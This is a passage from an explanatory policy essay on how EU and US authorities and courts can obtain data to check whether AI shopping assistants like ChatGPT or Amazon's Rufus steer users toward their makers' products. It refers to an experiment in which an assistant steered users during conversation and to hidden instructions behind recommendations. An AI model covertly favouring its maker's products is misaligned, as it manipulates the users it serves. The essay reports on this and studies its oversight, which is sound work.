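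When the Commission requests data to check compliance with the DSA, it may use the data only for that purpose, so it couldn't simply add them to an antitrust file. This limit doesn't apply to results that vetted researchers publish, which a competition authority, a consumer group or a rival can read.

It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays a Politico report that ordinary conversations may fall outside the rules. For example, the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they discuss whom to vote for. By the same logic,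 a search for suitcases under €120 would be covered, but a chat about which of two suitcases suits the user might not be.

In the e-book experiment, most of the steering happened in the conversation, so a risk assessment that excluded the chat function would miss it. But OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a related system.

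OpenAI sells few products of its own, so the powers may matter more for self-preferencing at other companies. The Commission designated Amazon's marketplace under the DSA in 2023, and Amazon challenged the designation in court. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, works inside that marketplace, so the same access rights should cover it. Researchers who want to know whether Rufus favours Amazon's own brands could request the data under existing law.

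The designation could also lead to stricter rules for ChatGPT. The DMA has no separate category for generative AI, but it does cover search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a DMA designation "no longer looks far-fetched", though OpenAI would have to meet further tests. If designated, OpenAI would be directly banned from ranking its own services more favourably, and the Commission could demand information under the DMA itself to enforce the ban.

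### What American authorities can demand

The United States has no equivalent law on access. The FTC can order a company to hand over documents when it suspects unfair or deceptive conduct. It can also require companies to answer detailed questions for a general study. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, about companion chatbots. It could ask similar questions about affiliated products and hidden instructions.

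No general federal law requires yearly audits of an assistant's shopping advice, so the FTC has to decide to request information from a company. Independent researchers have no right to a company's internal data. They can test the public website, but companies' terms of service often restrict automated requests, and a company can block accounts it detects making them.

The FTC also has weaker penalties to threaten companies with. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a more specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC couldn't use the legal provision it had often relied on to win refunds for consumers. An American regulator that catches a maker steering users for the first time may therefore be unable to impose any penalty, the F in the earlier inequality. Warner's bill would change this for agents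 that deal with large platforms.

Courts can force a company to disclose internal records. After Google lost the search case, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to inspect its records, but by then the case had lasted nearly five years. A luggage company that sues an assistant's maker can also demand documents, but usually only after convincing a judge that its complaint is plausible. Repeated tests of the public website could help most at this stage. They can't prove why an assistant recommends its maker's suitcase, but a large and consistent difference between its recommendations and those of competing assistants might persuade a judge to make the maker produce the instructions, logs and sales targets that could prove why.
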